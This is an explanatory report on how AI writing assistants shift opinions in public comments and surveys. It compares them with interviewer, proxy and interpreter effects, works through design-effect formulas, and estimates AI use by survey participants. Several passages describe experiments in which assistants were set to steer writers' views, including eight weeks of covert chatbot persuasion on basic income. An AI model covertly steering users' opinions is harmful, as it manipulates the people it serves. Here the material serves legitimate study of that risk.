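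First, the suggestion appears during a pause, when writers are working out what to say next, so they stop planning and read it. They then decide whether to include it, usually based on whether they agree with it, or at least don't disagree, and seldom on whether it is what they had meant to say. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Finally, writers make the text their own by changing words and adding examples from their lives. One deleted "overall" from a suggested sentence saying that social media was, overall, good for society, which softened the claim but kept the assistant's framing.

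The writers felt in control because they could reject or delete any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the tool offered. Some participants wrote rebuttals to suggestions they disliked, so even a rejected suggestion could set the subject. This may be why opinions also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions.

The writing logs support parts of this account. The median user took a quarter of their text from the tool but finished only about 10 percent sooner than people writing alone, which makes sense if they spent much of the saved time judging suggestions. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction, had 65 percent higher odds of typing something about it themselves. The influence could run in either direction, because the tool based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. The differences between the two versions of the assistant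 are firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. Users of the critical version wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and users of the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

These logs come from the 2023 experiment, so they help explain its result but don't replicate it. The same researchers also worked on all three co-writing studies, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

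This evidence doesn't establish why opinions change along with the text. Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust the attitude they report to match what they wrote, they may infer their attitude from what they wrote, or the AI's arguments may be fresher in their minds. The last is close to Zaller and Feldman's theory that people answer surveys based on whichever reasons come to mind. If that explanation is right, much of the shift should fade as people recall other reasons. If people are only trying to look consistent, part of the shift may not be a change of opinion.

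### Would an ordinary assistant have the same effect?

An assistant that wasn't built to take sides would probably have a smaller effect on what writers think about most issues. The researchers built their assistants to take sides, and 86 percent of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested in the first experiment supported the intended view. By contrast, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that GPT gave mostly neutral or ambivalent responses to neutral prompts on 77 of 107 propositions from the Swedish election.

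Other models took sides more often. Grok mostly argued purely in favour on 50 of the 107 propositions, and DeepSeek on 38. No model mostly argued against any proposition, which may partly reflect how the researchers worded the propositions. Assistants can also tilt text when a user asks only for better wording. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, a small Google model, tilted text on every topic tested, despite instructions to preserve the meaning. But these studies measured texts, not what users thought afterwards, so they can't show how much an ordinary assistant changes minds.

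The closest test of everyday use involved conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 0.36.

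The covert version had little effect, partly because the subject rarely arose. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned. This is reassuring about AI use in general but less so about public comments, because when someone is already writing about a congestion charge, every suggestion will concern it.

In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable towards it or balanced. The favourable chatbot moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, not far below the effect of autocomplete in the first co-writing study. But here too, the researchers had told the chatbot which side to favour.

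Another limitation is that the models tested, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are well behind current systems, which may write more convincing suggestions but may also be more even-handed by default. All the co-writing experiments also used autocomplete, whereas many people now ask a chatbot for a complete draft. A resident who asks for a letter supporting the congestion charge gets arguments for what she already believes. If the letter changes her opinion, it will probably make her more certain. An experiment in which the assistant pushes everyone towards one side is not designed to detect that effect.

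### Does the change last?

Neither co-writing experiment followed people long enough to determine whether the shift in opinion lasts. Jakesch and colleagues expected it to be temporary. The available evidence comes from conversations rather than co-writing, and suggests that opinions move back substantially but not completely.

In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, the effect three weeks later was 0.101 standard deviations, about 60 percent of its original size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. The loss was greater over a longer period in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where an average shift of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later.

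The effect of co-writing might last longer than that of conversations with GPT-4o, because people tend to find arguments they have worked out themselves more persuasive. It might also fade sooner, since a few suggested phrases contain less information than a long discussion. If it fades at the same rate, a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale would shrink to a little under 0.2 points after a month.

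### Changed opinion and mismeasured opinion

Suppose the resident who rated the congestion charge at 60 writes her comment with an assistant and afterwards rates the charge at 66. Readers place the comment at 70, ten points above her original opinion. Six of those points are a change in her opinion, and the other four are an error in measuring the opinion she now holds.

A pollster who calls the next day and records 66 has correctly measured the writer's current opinion. Subtracting six points to undo the assistant's influence would give her earlier opinion. People also change their minds after reading a newspaper or talking to a neighbour, and pollsters don't correct for that. One may well object to a company's software moving public opinion, but that is not a reason to object to the poll that detects the change.

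When the pollster's own questionnaire provides the AI assistant, the respondents are supposed to represent millions of people who never used it. If the tool moves respondents from 60 to 66 while everyone else stays at 60, a result of 66 is accurate for the sample but wrong for the public.

A rating that someone gives after AI help can't serve as the benchmark for her earlier opinion. Compared with her later rating of 66, the resident's text has drifted by only four points. The more the assistant persuades its users, the more faithful their texts will appear by this measure. Röttger and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting ratings before the AI wrote anything.

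Asking people afterwards to recall their earlier opinion is also an unreliable way to measure whether it changed. Jakesch and colleagues used this method because they worried that people who had just stated a view would feel bound to defend it, but the assistants had shifted the recollections too, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues avoided both problems by asking weeks in advance, and their control group shows whether opinions would have changed anyway.

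If the change fades, the timing of the measurement matters too. The resident may be back near 60 when the city council votes on the charge a few months later, but her comment will still read as 70.

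## What do surveys show about interviewers, proxies and interpreters?

Researchers have measured for decades how interviewers influence the answers they record. Differences between interviewers usually account for only one or two percent of the variation in answers, but they can make a poll much less precise if each interviewer questions many people. Having an interviewer can also shift results on sensitive questions by ten points or more. An AI assistant with thousands of users could cause both problems, but it differs from an interviewer in ways that limit how well the older figures can predict its effects.

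### How much answers depend on the interviewer

The standard measure of interviewers' influence on answers is the *intra-interviewer correlation*, ρ (rho), which the statistician Leslie Kish popularized in 1962. It is the share of the variance in answers that is due to interviewers. If ρ is 0, two people who spoke to the same interviewer are no more alike in their answers than two who spoke to different ones. If ρ is 1, everyone who speaks to a given interviewer gives the same answer. In Kish's two studies, one with 20 interviewers and one with nine, ρ ranged from 0 to 0.07 across 94 questions.

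To measure ρ properly, researchers have to assign respondents to interviewers at random. Otherwise, an interviewer who works in a wealthy suburb will seem to cause the answers that people there give. Random assignment is easy by telephone. *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects* (Schnell and Kreuter, 2005) reports an average ρ of 0.01 for a series of telephone surveys. For face-to-face surveys, *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* gives a range of 0.01 to 0.12, with most values below 0.02.

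Interviewer effects are much larger in some surveys. Beullens and Loosveldt (2016) note in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey* that ρ is far above the usual range in some of that survey's countries. In *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers*, which used data from an HIV self-testing trial in three Zambian border towns, interviewers accounted for a sixth of the variance on average. For questions about violence and psychological ill-health, they accounted for almost a third, even though they had received careful training.

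Interviewers influence answers partly by departing from the script. They reword questions, leave out answer options or offer help when someone hesitates. They also influence who answers. The University of Mannheim's *Free access to West and Blom (2017)* summarises a research synthesis that covers both, along with errors in finding households and processing data. West and Olson (2010), in *How Much of Interviewer Variance Is Really Nonresponse Error Variance?*, point out that researchers estimate ρ only from people who took part. An interviewer who is good at persuading busy parents to talk will record different answers from a colleague who isn't, even if neither affects what anyone says. Part of ρ may therefore reflect differences in who each interviewer persuaded to take part.

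### The design effect

Suppose a polling firm wants to measure average support for the congestion charge and has 20 interviewers each question 50 randomly assigned residents. Each recorded answer is the sum of three parts: the population average, an amount the interviewer adds to all their respondents' answers, and the respondent's own deviation from the average. If the total variance of the answers is σ², interviewers contribute ρσ² and respondents contribute (1 − ρ)σ².

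The firm then averages all 1,000 answers. The respondents' deviations average out over n = 1,000 people, which leaves a variance of (1 − ρ)σ²/n. The interviewers' contributions average out over only k = 20 interviewers, which leaves ρσ²/k. Since n is k times m, the number of interviews per interviewer, the two terms add up to:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate. With ρ = 0.01 and m = 50, it is 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49. The margin of error is then about 22 percent wider than the firm would calculate if it ignored the clustering by interviewer. The 1,000 interviews contain as much information as about 670 independent ones, a figure called the *effective sample size*.

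A small ρ matters because the formula multiplies it by the workload. Olson, Smyth and colleagues calculate in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (2020) that a ρ of 0.02 nearly doubles the variance when each interviewer conducts 50 interviews. If the polling firm instead hired 100 interviewers to conduct ten interviews each, the design effect at ρ = 0.01 would fall from 1.49 to 1.09. In the Zambian study, 16 interviewers each conducted at least 60 interviews. With 60 each and a ρ of one sixth, the design effect is about 10.8, so an estimate from 960 interviews is about as precise as one from 89 independent interviews.

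In most national face-to-face surveys, one interviewer covers each neighbourhood, so it is hard to tell whether respondents give similar answers because of the interviewer or because neighbours are alike. To separate the two explanations, Schnell and Kreuter used a German survey about fear of crime in which two survey companies each sent a different interviewer to the same neighbourhoods. They also ran a mail survey there. Across 118 items, interviewers accounted for an average of 77 percent of the clustering of answers within neighbourhoods. Clustering increased standard errors by about 39 percent in each face-to-face survey, compared with about 10 percent in the mail survey, which had no interviewers.

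Many researchers who use survey data ignore interviewer effects. Beullens and Loosveldt searched 221 journal articles from 2013 that used the European Social Survey. Only 13 contained the word "interviewer", and none of those discussed interviewer effects.

Ignoring the problem can also create false relationships between answers. Beullens and Loosveldt give an invented example in which one interviewer's respondents overstate both their calorie intake and their weight for their height, while another's understate both. The two measures then appear more closely related than they are. The same could happen if one AI assistant made its users sound keener on both congestion charges and cycle lanes than another did. An analyst might conclude that people who support one policy tend to support the other, when the correlation came from differences between the assistants.

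### Opinions and facts

Studies have disagreed about whether interviewers influence answers to attitude questions more than answers to factual ones. Groves and Magilavy (1986), in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, combined estimates of interviewer effects (ρ) from nine surveys and found little difference between factual and attitude questions, or between open and closed ones. They also found that estimates of ρ are unstable with the 30 to 40 interviewers that most of those surveys employed, which may explain why small studies reached conflicting conclusions.

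RECENS's *New publication by Ádám Stefkovics, Anna Sára Ligeti et al* (2025) describes a much larger analysis, with 29,330 estimates of ρ from 984 questions in 28 countries. Interviewer influence was especially likely on questions about attitudes and other non-factual matters, and on questions late in the interview. This analysis deserves more weight than any single small study. But the data came from the European Social Survey, in which interviewers usually work close to home, so some of the similarity between answers given to the same interviewer may reflect neighbours who share opinions.

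Schnell and Kreuter's design avoids much of that difficulty, and their results also suggest that interviewers affect answers to opinion questions more. Interviewers accounted for 83 percent of the clustering on non-factual items and 71 percent on factual ones. Clustering is only part of the variation in answers, so these figures don't mean that interviewers determined most of what people said.

Whether a question was sensitive mattered at least as much. Interviewers accounted for 84 percent of the clustering on sensitive items and 69 percent on the rest, and among sensitive items it made no difference whether the question was factual. Even on a factual question about the distance to the nearest train station, interviewers accounted for 67 percent. Many people don't know that distance, so they may have looked to the interviewer for help.

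Schnell and Kreuter's explanation is that interviewers have the most influence when a topic is unfamiliar or the respondent has no settled answer. If that also holds for AI assistants, they should influence comments on the operating hours of a congestion charge more than comments on abortion. Public consultations often concern technical details that few people have thought about, so consultations may be more exposed to this influence than ordinary political polls.

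### Effects that all interviewers share

A low ρ means that interviewers differ little from one another, but they could still all bias answers in the same direction. If every interviewer raised every answer by five points, ρ would be 0 and the average would be five points too high. To detect a shared error, researchers need to compare these answers with ones collected by a different type of interviewer or with no interviewer.

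The best-known interviewer effect involves race. Pew Research Center (2017) summarises studies in which both black and white Americans expressed more favourable attitudes towards black people to black interviewers than to white ones. If nearly all of a firm's interviewers are white, hiring more white interviewers will not remove the bias.

In telephone surveys, the effect of the interviewer's race depends on what respondents assume about the caller. When white respondents with white interviewers had the chance to guess the interviewer's race, 68 percent guessed correctly, 20 percent guessed wrongly and the rest did not guess.

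An interviewer's identity doesn't always affect people's answers, even when it is relevant to the questions. *He Said, She Said* examined 1,548 pairs of interviewers and respondents in Hungary. The interviewer's gender had no direct effect on respondents' expressed attitudes to gender, and there was only weak evidence that it mattered for particular combinations of interviewer and respondent.

Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* reports a larger test of what changes when there is no interviewer. In 2014 Pew randomly assigned 3,003 members of its American panel to answer 60 questions either by telephone or online. The results differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points, ranging from 0 to 18. This average somewhat overstates the typical effect, because some of each difference is chance and because Pew compared either a commonly reported answer or the answer with the largest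 gap, whichever gave the bigger difference.

| Answer | Telephone (%) | Web (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very satisfied with family life | 62 | 44 |
| Gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination | 62 | 48 |
| Very unfavourable view of Hillary Clinton | 19 | 27 |
| The same, among Republicans and those leaning Republican | 36 | 53 |
| US should be less involved in the Israeli–Palestinian dispute | 37 | 45 |
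| Anti-terrorism policies restrict civil liberties too much | 50 | 51 |

Questions about what people had done the day before, such as reading a newspaper or exercising, showed no significant difference. But factual questions did not always show smaller differences than opinion questions. Online respondents were more likely to report having been unable to afford food or medical care, an embarrassing fact, while the opinion question on anti-terrorism policies showed almost no difference.

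Pew attributes most of the largest differences to people's wish to make a good impression on the interviewer. That is plausible, but the experiment has no independent record of what respondents believed. Some of the gap could come from the format. For example, the online questionnaire listed "Never heard of/Not sure" as an answer about politicians, while telephone interviewers accepted that answer only if respondents volunteered it.

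Interviewers can also shift the answers of different groups in opposite directions. White respondents were more likely to say that black people face a lot of discrimination when they answered by telephone (50 percent) than online (37 percent). Among black respondents, the figures were 71 percent by telephone and 86 percent online. The gap between the two groups was 21 points by telephone and 49 points online. The figure for the whole public differed by only ten points between telephone and online, so someone who checked only that figure would miss most of the effect.

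### Proxies and interpreters

A proxy answers in place of the respondent, usually because the respondent is ill, absent or unable to communicate. An interpreter translates the questions and answers. The values of ρ above describe interviewers, and there is no good reason to assume they apply to proxies or interpreters.

The difference between facts and opinions should be larger with proxies. A woman who lives with her father probably knows whether he saw a doctor last week, but she may have to guess whether he would support a congestion charge, and her own view could easily influence the guess. Olson and colleagues say that relatives who are only present during an interview may help someone remember a difficult detail, but also take away the privacy that people need to answer sensitive questions honestly.

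A proxy normally answers for one person, so m is 1 and the design effect is also 1. Random mistakes will largely cancel out, but if proxies lean one way, the bias grows with their share of the answers. If proxies supply 10 percent of a survey's answers and each understates support by five points, the overall average will be half a point too low.

The error that proxies cause is difficult to measure because people who need a proxy tend to differ from people who don't. If a survey finds less support for cycling policies among respondents with proxies, that may be because many of them are too ill to cycle. A researcher could ask the respondent and the proxy the same questions, but only when the respondent is able to answer, so this check is not possible for the people who most need a proxy. AI assistance presents a milder version of this problem, since someone who cannot write a comment unaided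 has no unaided text to compare with the assisted one.

An interpreter, like an interviewer, usually works with many respondents, so a habit of translation can affect a whole group. For example, one interpreter might handle all 40 interviews with a city's Somali speakers and translate "somewhat in favour" with a phrase that sounds much stronger. If this raised the group's average by ten points, the overall average in a survey of 1,000 residents would rise by only 0.4 points, and the mistake would probably go unnoticed.

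Interpreters resemble AI assistants more than interviewers do, because interpreters choose the words that enter the record. The main difference is that an AI user can read the draft and change it, whereas a respondent who needs an interpreter usually can't judge the translation. The AI user loses that advantage when she asks for a draft in a language she reads poorly.

### Applying the formula to AI assistants

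A busy interviewer might speak to 70 people in a telephone survey, but far more people can use the same AI assistant. If 3,400 people write to the city with the same assistant, and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 3,399 × 0.01, or about 35, and the effective sample size is about 97. More comments would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

This illustration only borrows ρ from telephone interviewers, and nobody has established its value for people who write with AI assistants. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured a related quantity by having language models rate the same item ten times. One model's ratings of an item had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

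Those correlations would be far too high for the city's comments, since 3,400 residents supply different opinions and reasons, while the models in that study judged the same item repeatedly. The finding is more relevant to an agency that scores comments with a model, because if the model misreads a comment, asking it nine more times will probably not correct the mistake.

Residents would normally use several assistants. If the assistants' errors are independent, together they add ρσ² times the sum of the squared user shares to the variance of the average. The *effective number of assistants* is 1 divided by that sum. With shares of 60, 25 and 15 percent, the sum is 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445, so the effective number is about 2.2. With three equal shares, it would be 3. In the example with 3,400 writers, moving from one assistant to the 60/25/15 mix would raise the effective sample size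 from 97 to about 211.

Even that gain may be overstated, because the calculation assumes that the assistants' errors are unrelated. The models in *IssueBench* and in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues behaved much alike. If every assistant adds three points to a text, that shared error is as large as if everyone used the same one, however evenly people divide among the assistants.

### Why one assistant's shift is a bias

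The design effect assumes that the firm drew its interviewers at random from a large pool. Some interviewers raise the result by a few points and others lower it, so a different team would produce a different average. A wider margin of error is a sensible way to allow for this. But the residents in the example all use the same assistant, and if they use it again for next year's consultation, it will probably produce a similar error.

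If opinions in the city have a standard deviation of 25 points, a ρ of 0.01 means that assistants typically differ by about 2.5 points in what they add to a text, since the square root of 0.01 is 0.1 and 0.1 times 25 is 2.5. For its 3,400 comments, the city will report a margin of error of about ±0.8 points if it ignores the assistant and about ±5 points if it applies the design effect.

The wider margin reflects the uncertainty better, but it is still centred on the wrong number. If the assistant adds 2.5 points, the estimate is 2.5 points too high, and the city would do better to measure that amount and subtract it. It can't do so from the comments alone. A polling firm with 20 interviewers can compare their results, but when everyone uses the same assistant, there is nothing to compare it with. The city would need texts written without the assistant, or ratings of the opinions the writers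 actually hold.

So a single assistant's shift is better treated as bias. Pew's comparison of telephone and web answers is a closer parallel than the studies of ρ, because it measures how a whole method of collecting answers affects the results. The design effect is more useful for differences between assistants, when there are enough assistants and their errors aren't all in the same direction.

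### Where the comparison with interviewers fails

A polling firm assigns its interviewers, but people choose their own AI assistants. If drivers who oppose the congestion charge prefer one assistant and cyclists who support it prefer another, the two groups' texts will differ even if neither assistant influences them. An analyst who estimated ρ from those texts would wrongly attribute the political difference to the assistants. Röttger and colleagues avoided this problem by having every writer work with all three models.

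An assistant also has more opportunity than an interviewer to affect the answer. Interviewers who follow the rules read out a question and record the reply, and even one who rephrases the question does not add arguments or a conclusion to the reply. An assistant can add both, which suggests that it could have a larger effect, particularly if it drafts a whole comment from a few notes.

But ρ is a poor measure of an assistant's effect, because the formula assumes that each mediator adds the same amount to everyone's answer, and an assistant adapts to its user. An assistant that produces an extremity shift moves supporters' answers up and opponents' answers down. If the two groups balance, ρ could be close to zero even though every text is wrong.

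The best reason to trust an assistant more than an interviewer is that the user approves the final text. Survey respondents rarely see what an interviewer has written down, but a user can read the assistant's draft and delete anything she doesn't believe. This protection may be weak in practice, since the writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues left most of the AI drafts unedited.

An assistant may also make people more candid, because they don't have to state an unpopular opinion to another person. In Pew's experiment, respondents gave more ratings near the middle of the scale by telephone than online. For example, when rating Democratic leaders in Congress from 0 to 100, 45 percent of telephone respondents chose a number between 34 and 66, compared with 36 percent online. If the online answers were more honest, the moderate answers given to interviewers were partly politeness,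 and the more extreme answers given online were more accurate.

Politeness can't explain the extremity shift that Röttger and colleagues found, because their participants wrote their own paragraphs and edited the AI versions online, with no interviewer present. It is unclear how much social pressure remains without an interviewer. *Investigator Characteristics and Respondent Behavior in Online Surveys* describes an experiment that varied the researcher's name to suggest a different race or gender and detected no difference in answers. A name in an advertisement and on a consent form is a much weaker cue than a voice, so the result is only modest evidence that online respondents feel unobserved.

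Any gain in candour would be greatest for people who would otherwise have had to speak to an interviewer or at a public meeting, but it may be lost if their comments are published. A man who would never tell an interviewer that he opposes a homeless shelter on his street might tell an assistant. If the city publishes comments with names, he still has the same reason to soften what he submits.

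## How common is AI help in survey answers, and what does it change?

People probably use AI help for only a small share of their survey answers. The best measurement of *uptake*, the share of responses written with AI help, is about 1 percent, from a website that pays people to take part in studies. An often-cited figure of 34 percent is the share of people who have ever used AI for an answer, not the share of answers written with it. A figure of 84 percent comes from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs that had trouble with careless responses long before ChatGPT.

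### Counting people and counting answers

Most of the evidence comes from Prolific, a website through which researchers recruit and pay participants. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) surveyed about 800 Prolific users, and 34 percent said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. According to the news site TechRound, about a quarter of the sample said they did so sometimes. The 34 percent counts someone who tried ChatGPT once, on one question, the same as someone who uses it every day, so it doesn't measure the share of Prolific answers that AI wrote.

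In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured AI help using the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers rather than the workers' memories. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. The researchers matched the times of the conversations to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. They counted a submission as assisted if ChatGPT's output answered a question or contributed materially to an answer.

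The same researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. They asked about 500 of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. The others took part in a list experiment, in which people read a few statements and report only how many are true for them. Only some of the lists include a statement about using AI, so the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who have used it, without anyone having to admit to it individually.

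| What the researchers counted | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Workers who said, when asked directly, that they had ever used AI on a study | 11.3% |
| The same, estimated from the list experiment | 14.2% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users whose histories showed help with at least one submission | 68.4% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users who had help with at least 2% of their submissions | 13.5% |
| Submissions by weekly ChatGPT users that involved help | 1.0% |

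Although 68 percent of the 408 workers used ChatGPT at least once, only 1 percent of their submissions were assisted, because workers made about 1,750 submissions each on average and most rarely used it. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each, while the other 387 averaged fewer than seven.

Self-reports seem to miss much of this use. About 63 percent of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68 percent of those had used it on a study, as the donated histories suggest, then at least 43 percent of all the workers had done so. That is about three times the list experiment's estimate and nearly four times the share who said so when asked directly. Some of the gap may exist because the 408 donors had taken an unusual number of studies, or because people forget a single question they asked ChatGPT two years ago. The list experiment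 was supposed to remove the embarrassment of admitting to AI use, but its estimate was not significantly higher than the direct question's.

People may also disagree about what counts as using AI. In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) asked 1,201 German Prolific users whether and how they used AI in their work on the platform, with separate answers for different kinds of help. Six percent said they used it to generate text or choose between options, another 21 percent or so used it for minor language revisions, and 73 percent did not use it. Combining the two kinds of help would have given 27 percent, not far from the 34 percent reported by Zhang and colleagues. The 6 percent matters more for studying opinions, although the grammar corrections that Abdulhai and colleagues tested occasionally changed an argument too.

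The 1 percent figure may miss some AI help, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories and three-quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. But all 408 donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, which should make their uptake higher than that of Prolific workers in general. The researchers couldn't check whether the workers submitted what ChatGPT gave them. They found no upward trend over more than three years, but their records stop in February 2026.

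A more important limitation for open-ended questions is that the 1 percent covers all studies, including many that may have asked for no writing. ChatGPT helped with a free-form response in 57.5 percent of the assisted submissions, or about 0.6 percent of all submissions. If only one study in ten asked for written answers, ChatGPT would have helped write answers in nearly 6 percent of the submissions that contained them. Sehgal and colleagues don't report how many studies asked for writing, so the rate for written answers could be several times the overall 1 percent.

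Workers who used ChatGPT may still have answered most of the questions alone. Forty percent of the assisted submissions involved a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically less than a third of the time the worker spent on the study.

### The high figures

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for AI use within one survey, so their figures are shares of responses, not of people who had ever used AI. In July and August 2025, they asked five groups of about 50 Americans for their views on drones and privacy. Their software recorded typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if a participant copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted to using AI.

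In the standard five-minute version, they suspected 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. They suspected only 2 percent in a longer version on Prolific. The 8 percent figure represents four people in a group of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent. That range is compatible with Sehgal and colleagues' data if most AI use occurs in written answers.

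The difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, but it is a poor guide to how ordinary survey respondents behave. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, while none of the Prolific participants did. Some of the 49 responses may therefore have come from people working together, or from one person with several accounts. Pollsters who recruit on Mechanical Turk face a wider problem than people seeking help with their writing.

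Other high estimates measure something broader than AI use, or come from tasks that suit a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45 percent of submissions. Xu and Malkin describe that figure as the share of participants who copied or pasted text, so it is an upper limit on AI use. In their own survey, 31 percent copied or pasted something at least once, and some of those participants may only have moved a sentence or looked up a word. Xu and Malkin also cite an estimate that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used AI when asked to summarise a text. Summarising is tedious and a chatbot does it well, so the estimate is a poor guide to how often people use AI to answer a question such as "What do you think of the congestion charge?"

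### Written answers

Zhang and colleagues studied how AI might change the content of open-ended answers by comparing text from AI models with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The AI text was more uniform and more positive, especially when it described social groups in response to sensitive questions.

If many respondents submitted text like this, a survey about attitudes to immigrants or welfare recipients would record more warmth and less disagreement than exists. The British readers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues likewise saw less anger in AI-assisted paragraphs than in unaided ones. But Zhang and colleagues compared human answers with answers generated by a model, so their result applies best to respondents who have a model write the whole answer. It probably overstates the effect for those who ask for help with their own draft.

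In a real survey, Xu and Malkin asked participants how drone operators should handle people's data. The suspected AI answers had a median of 31 words and covered four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest. They also resembled one another more closely. Almost 30 percent of the other participants wanted operators to delete their data, but only 11 percent of the suspected AI answers mentioned this.

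That difference matters because researchers often summarise open-ended answers by counting how many people mention each theme. Someone who cares about one thing and writes one sentence adds one mention to the count, while an answer with four themes adds four, including some the respondent may never have thought about. A modest number of AI answers could therefore make a public with one main complaint appear to have many mild ones. This error differs from the extremity shift that Röttger and colleagues found, and a 0–100 rating of each text could miss it entirely.

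De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, tested how much suspected AI answers affected the conclusions of four surveys that recruited mainly through Prolific. They identified suspicious written answers by hand and repeated the analysis without the participants who gave them. The fixed-choice results mostly stayed the same, although the figures for some groups shifted moderately. The themes in the written answers changed more.

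This fits the expectation that written answers are more exposed than multiple-choice ones, but the researchers chose whom to remove by reading the written answers. Removing the most formulaic texts is bound to change the remaining texts, while the same people's multiple-choice answers may look like everyone else's. The comparison also can't recover what the removed people thought, so if they were real people with real opinions, the smaller sample has lost those opinions.

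AI help can also shrink a difference that a survey was designed to detect. Pollsters often give two groups differently worded questions and compare the answers. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) in which AI help with 10 percent of answers reduced an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. The same reduction would occur if the experiment had no effect on the assisted answers, because 90 percent of 0.40 is 0.36. The error can also go in the other direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite another simulation in which AI help with 4.4 percent of answers inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

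### Fixed-choice answers

People sometimes ask an AI assistant which of the listed answers to pick. Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6 percent of assisted submissions involved help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer. These made up about half a percent of all submissions. That figure includes quiz and comprehension questions, so the share that involved choosing an opinion from a list must be smaller.

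Xu and Malkin found that people they suspected of using AI gave very different answers to fixed-choice questions, differing significantly from everyone else on six of the nine they classed as opinion questions. Suspected users were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms and with operators combining data from several encounters. They were less likely to support strict data rules in both public and private spaces, and more likely to claim they had flown a drone or seen one make a delivery.

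Careless clicking could produce this pattern, and Xu and Malkin don't know whether anyone used AI for these questions, so the results don't show that AI models give answers that show less concern about privacy. Suppose people who read the question rate their comfort with being filmed in their bedroom at 1.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who clicks at random will average 3 and appear much more comfortable. Where most people strongly support a rule, random clicks will lower the average. People who click at random would also report experiences they never had.

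The comprehension check supports this explanation. Only 67 percent of suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 91 percent of the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them. Anyone who pasted the question into a chatbot should have done better than the average reader, so many of the suspected users probably used AI for the written questions and rushed through the rest themselves.

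In this comparison, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 other participants came from Prolific. Comparing the two groups is therefore almost the same as comparing the two platforms, whose users might have given different answers about drones even without AI. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare users and non-users on the same platform, and preferably assign the AI help at random.

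### Paid volunteers, random samples and interviewers

Prolific and Mechanical Turk are *opt-in* sources, because people sign themselves up. Many online polls recruit the same way, through advertisements and reward schemes. A *probability panel* invites people the pollster picks at random, for example from a list of all home addresses. Both groups have a similar opportunity to use AI when answering online, but the people and their incentives differ.

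*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans that Pew Research Center ran shortly after the 2024 presidential election. One question asked respondents what they would like politicians to know about their own situation. About 1 percent of the answers were probably AI-generated, and another 11 percent had other faults, such as gibberish or an unrelated remark like "Pizza". The researchers probably missed some AI answers, because the ones they recognised had a conspicuous style. The survey is also two years old.

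In that survey, people who made no effort to answer truthfully were a bigger problem than AI. Eighteen percent of respondents claimed at least one experience they had almost certainly never had, and 10 percent said they had visited the International Space Station. Yet the survey's vote estimate looked fairly good. It showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48 percent, which was correct for Harris and two points too low for Trump.

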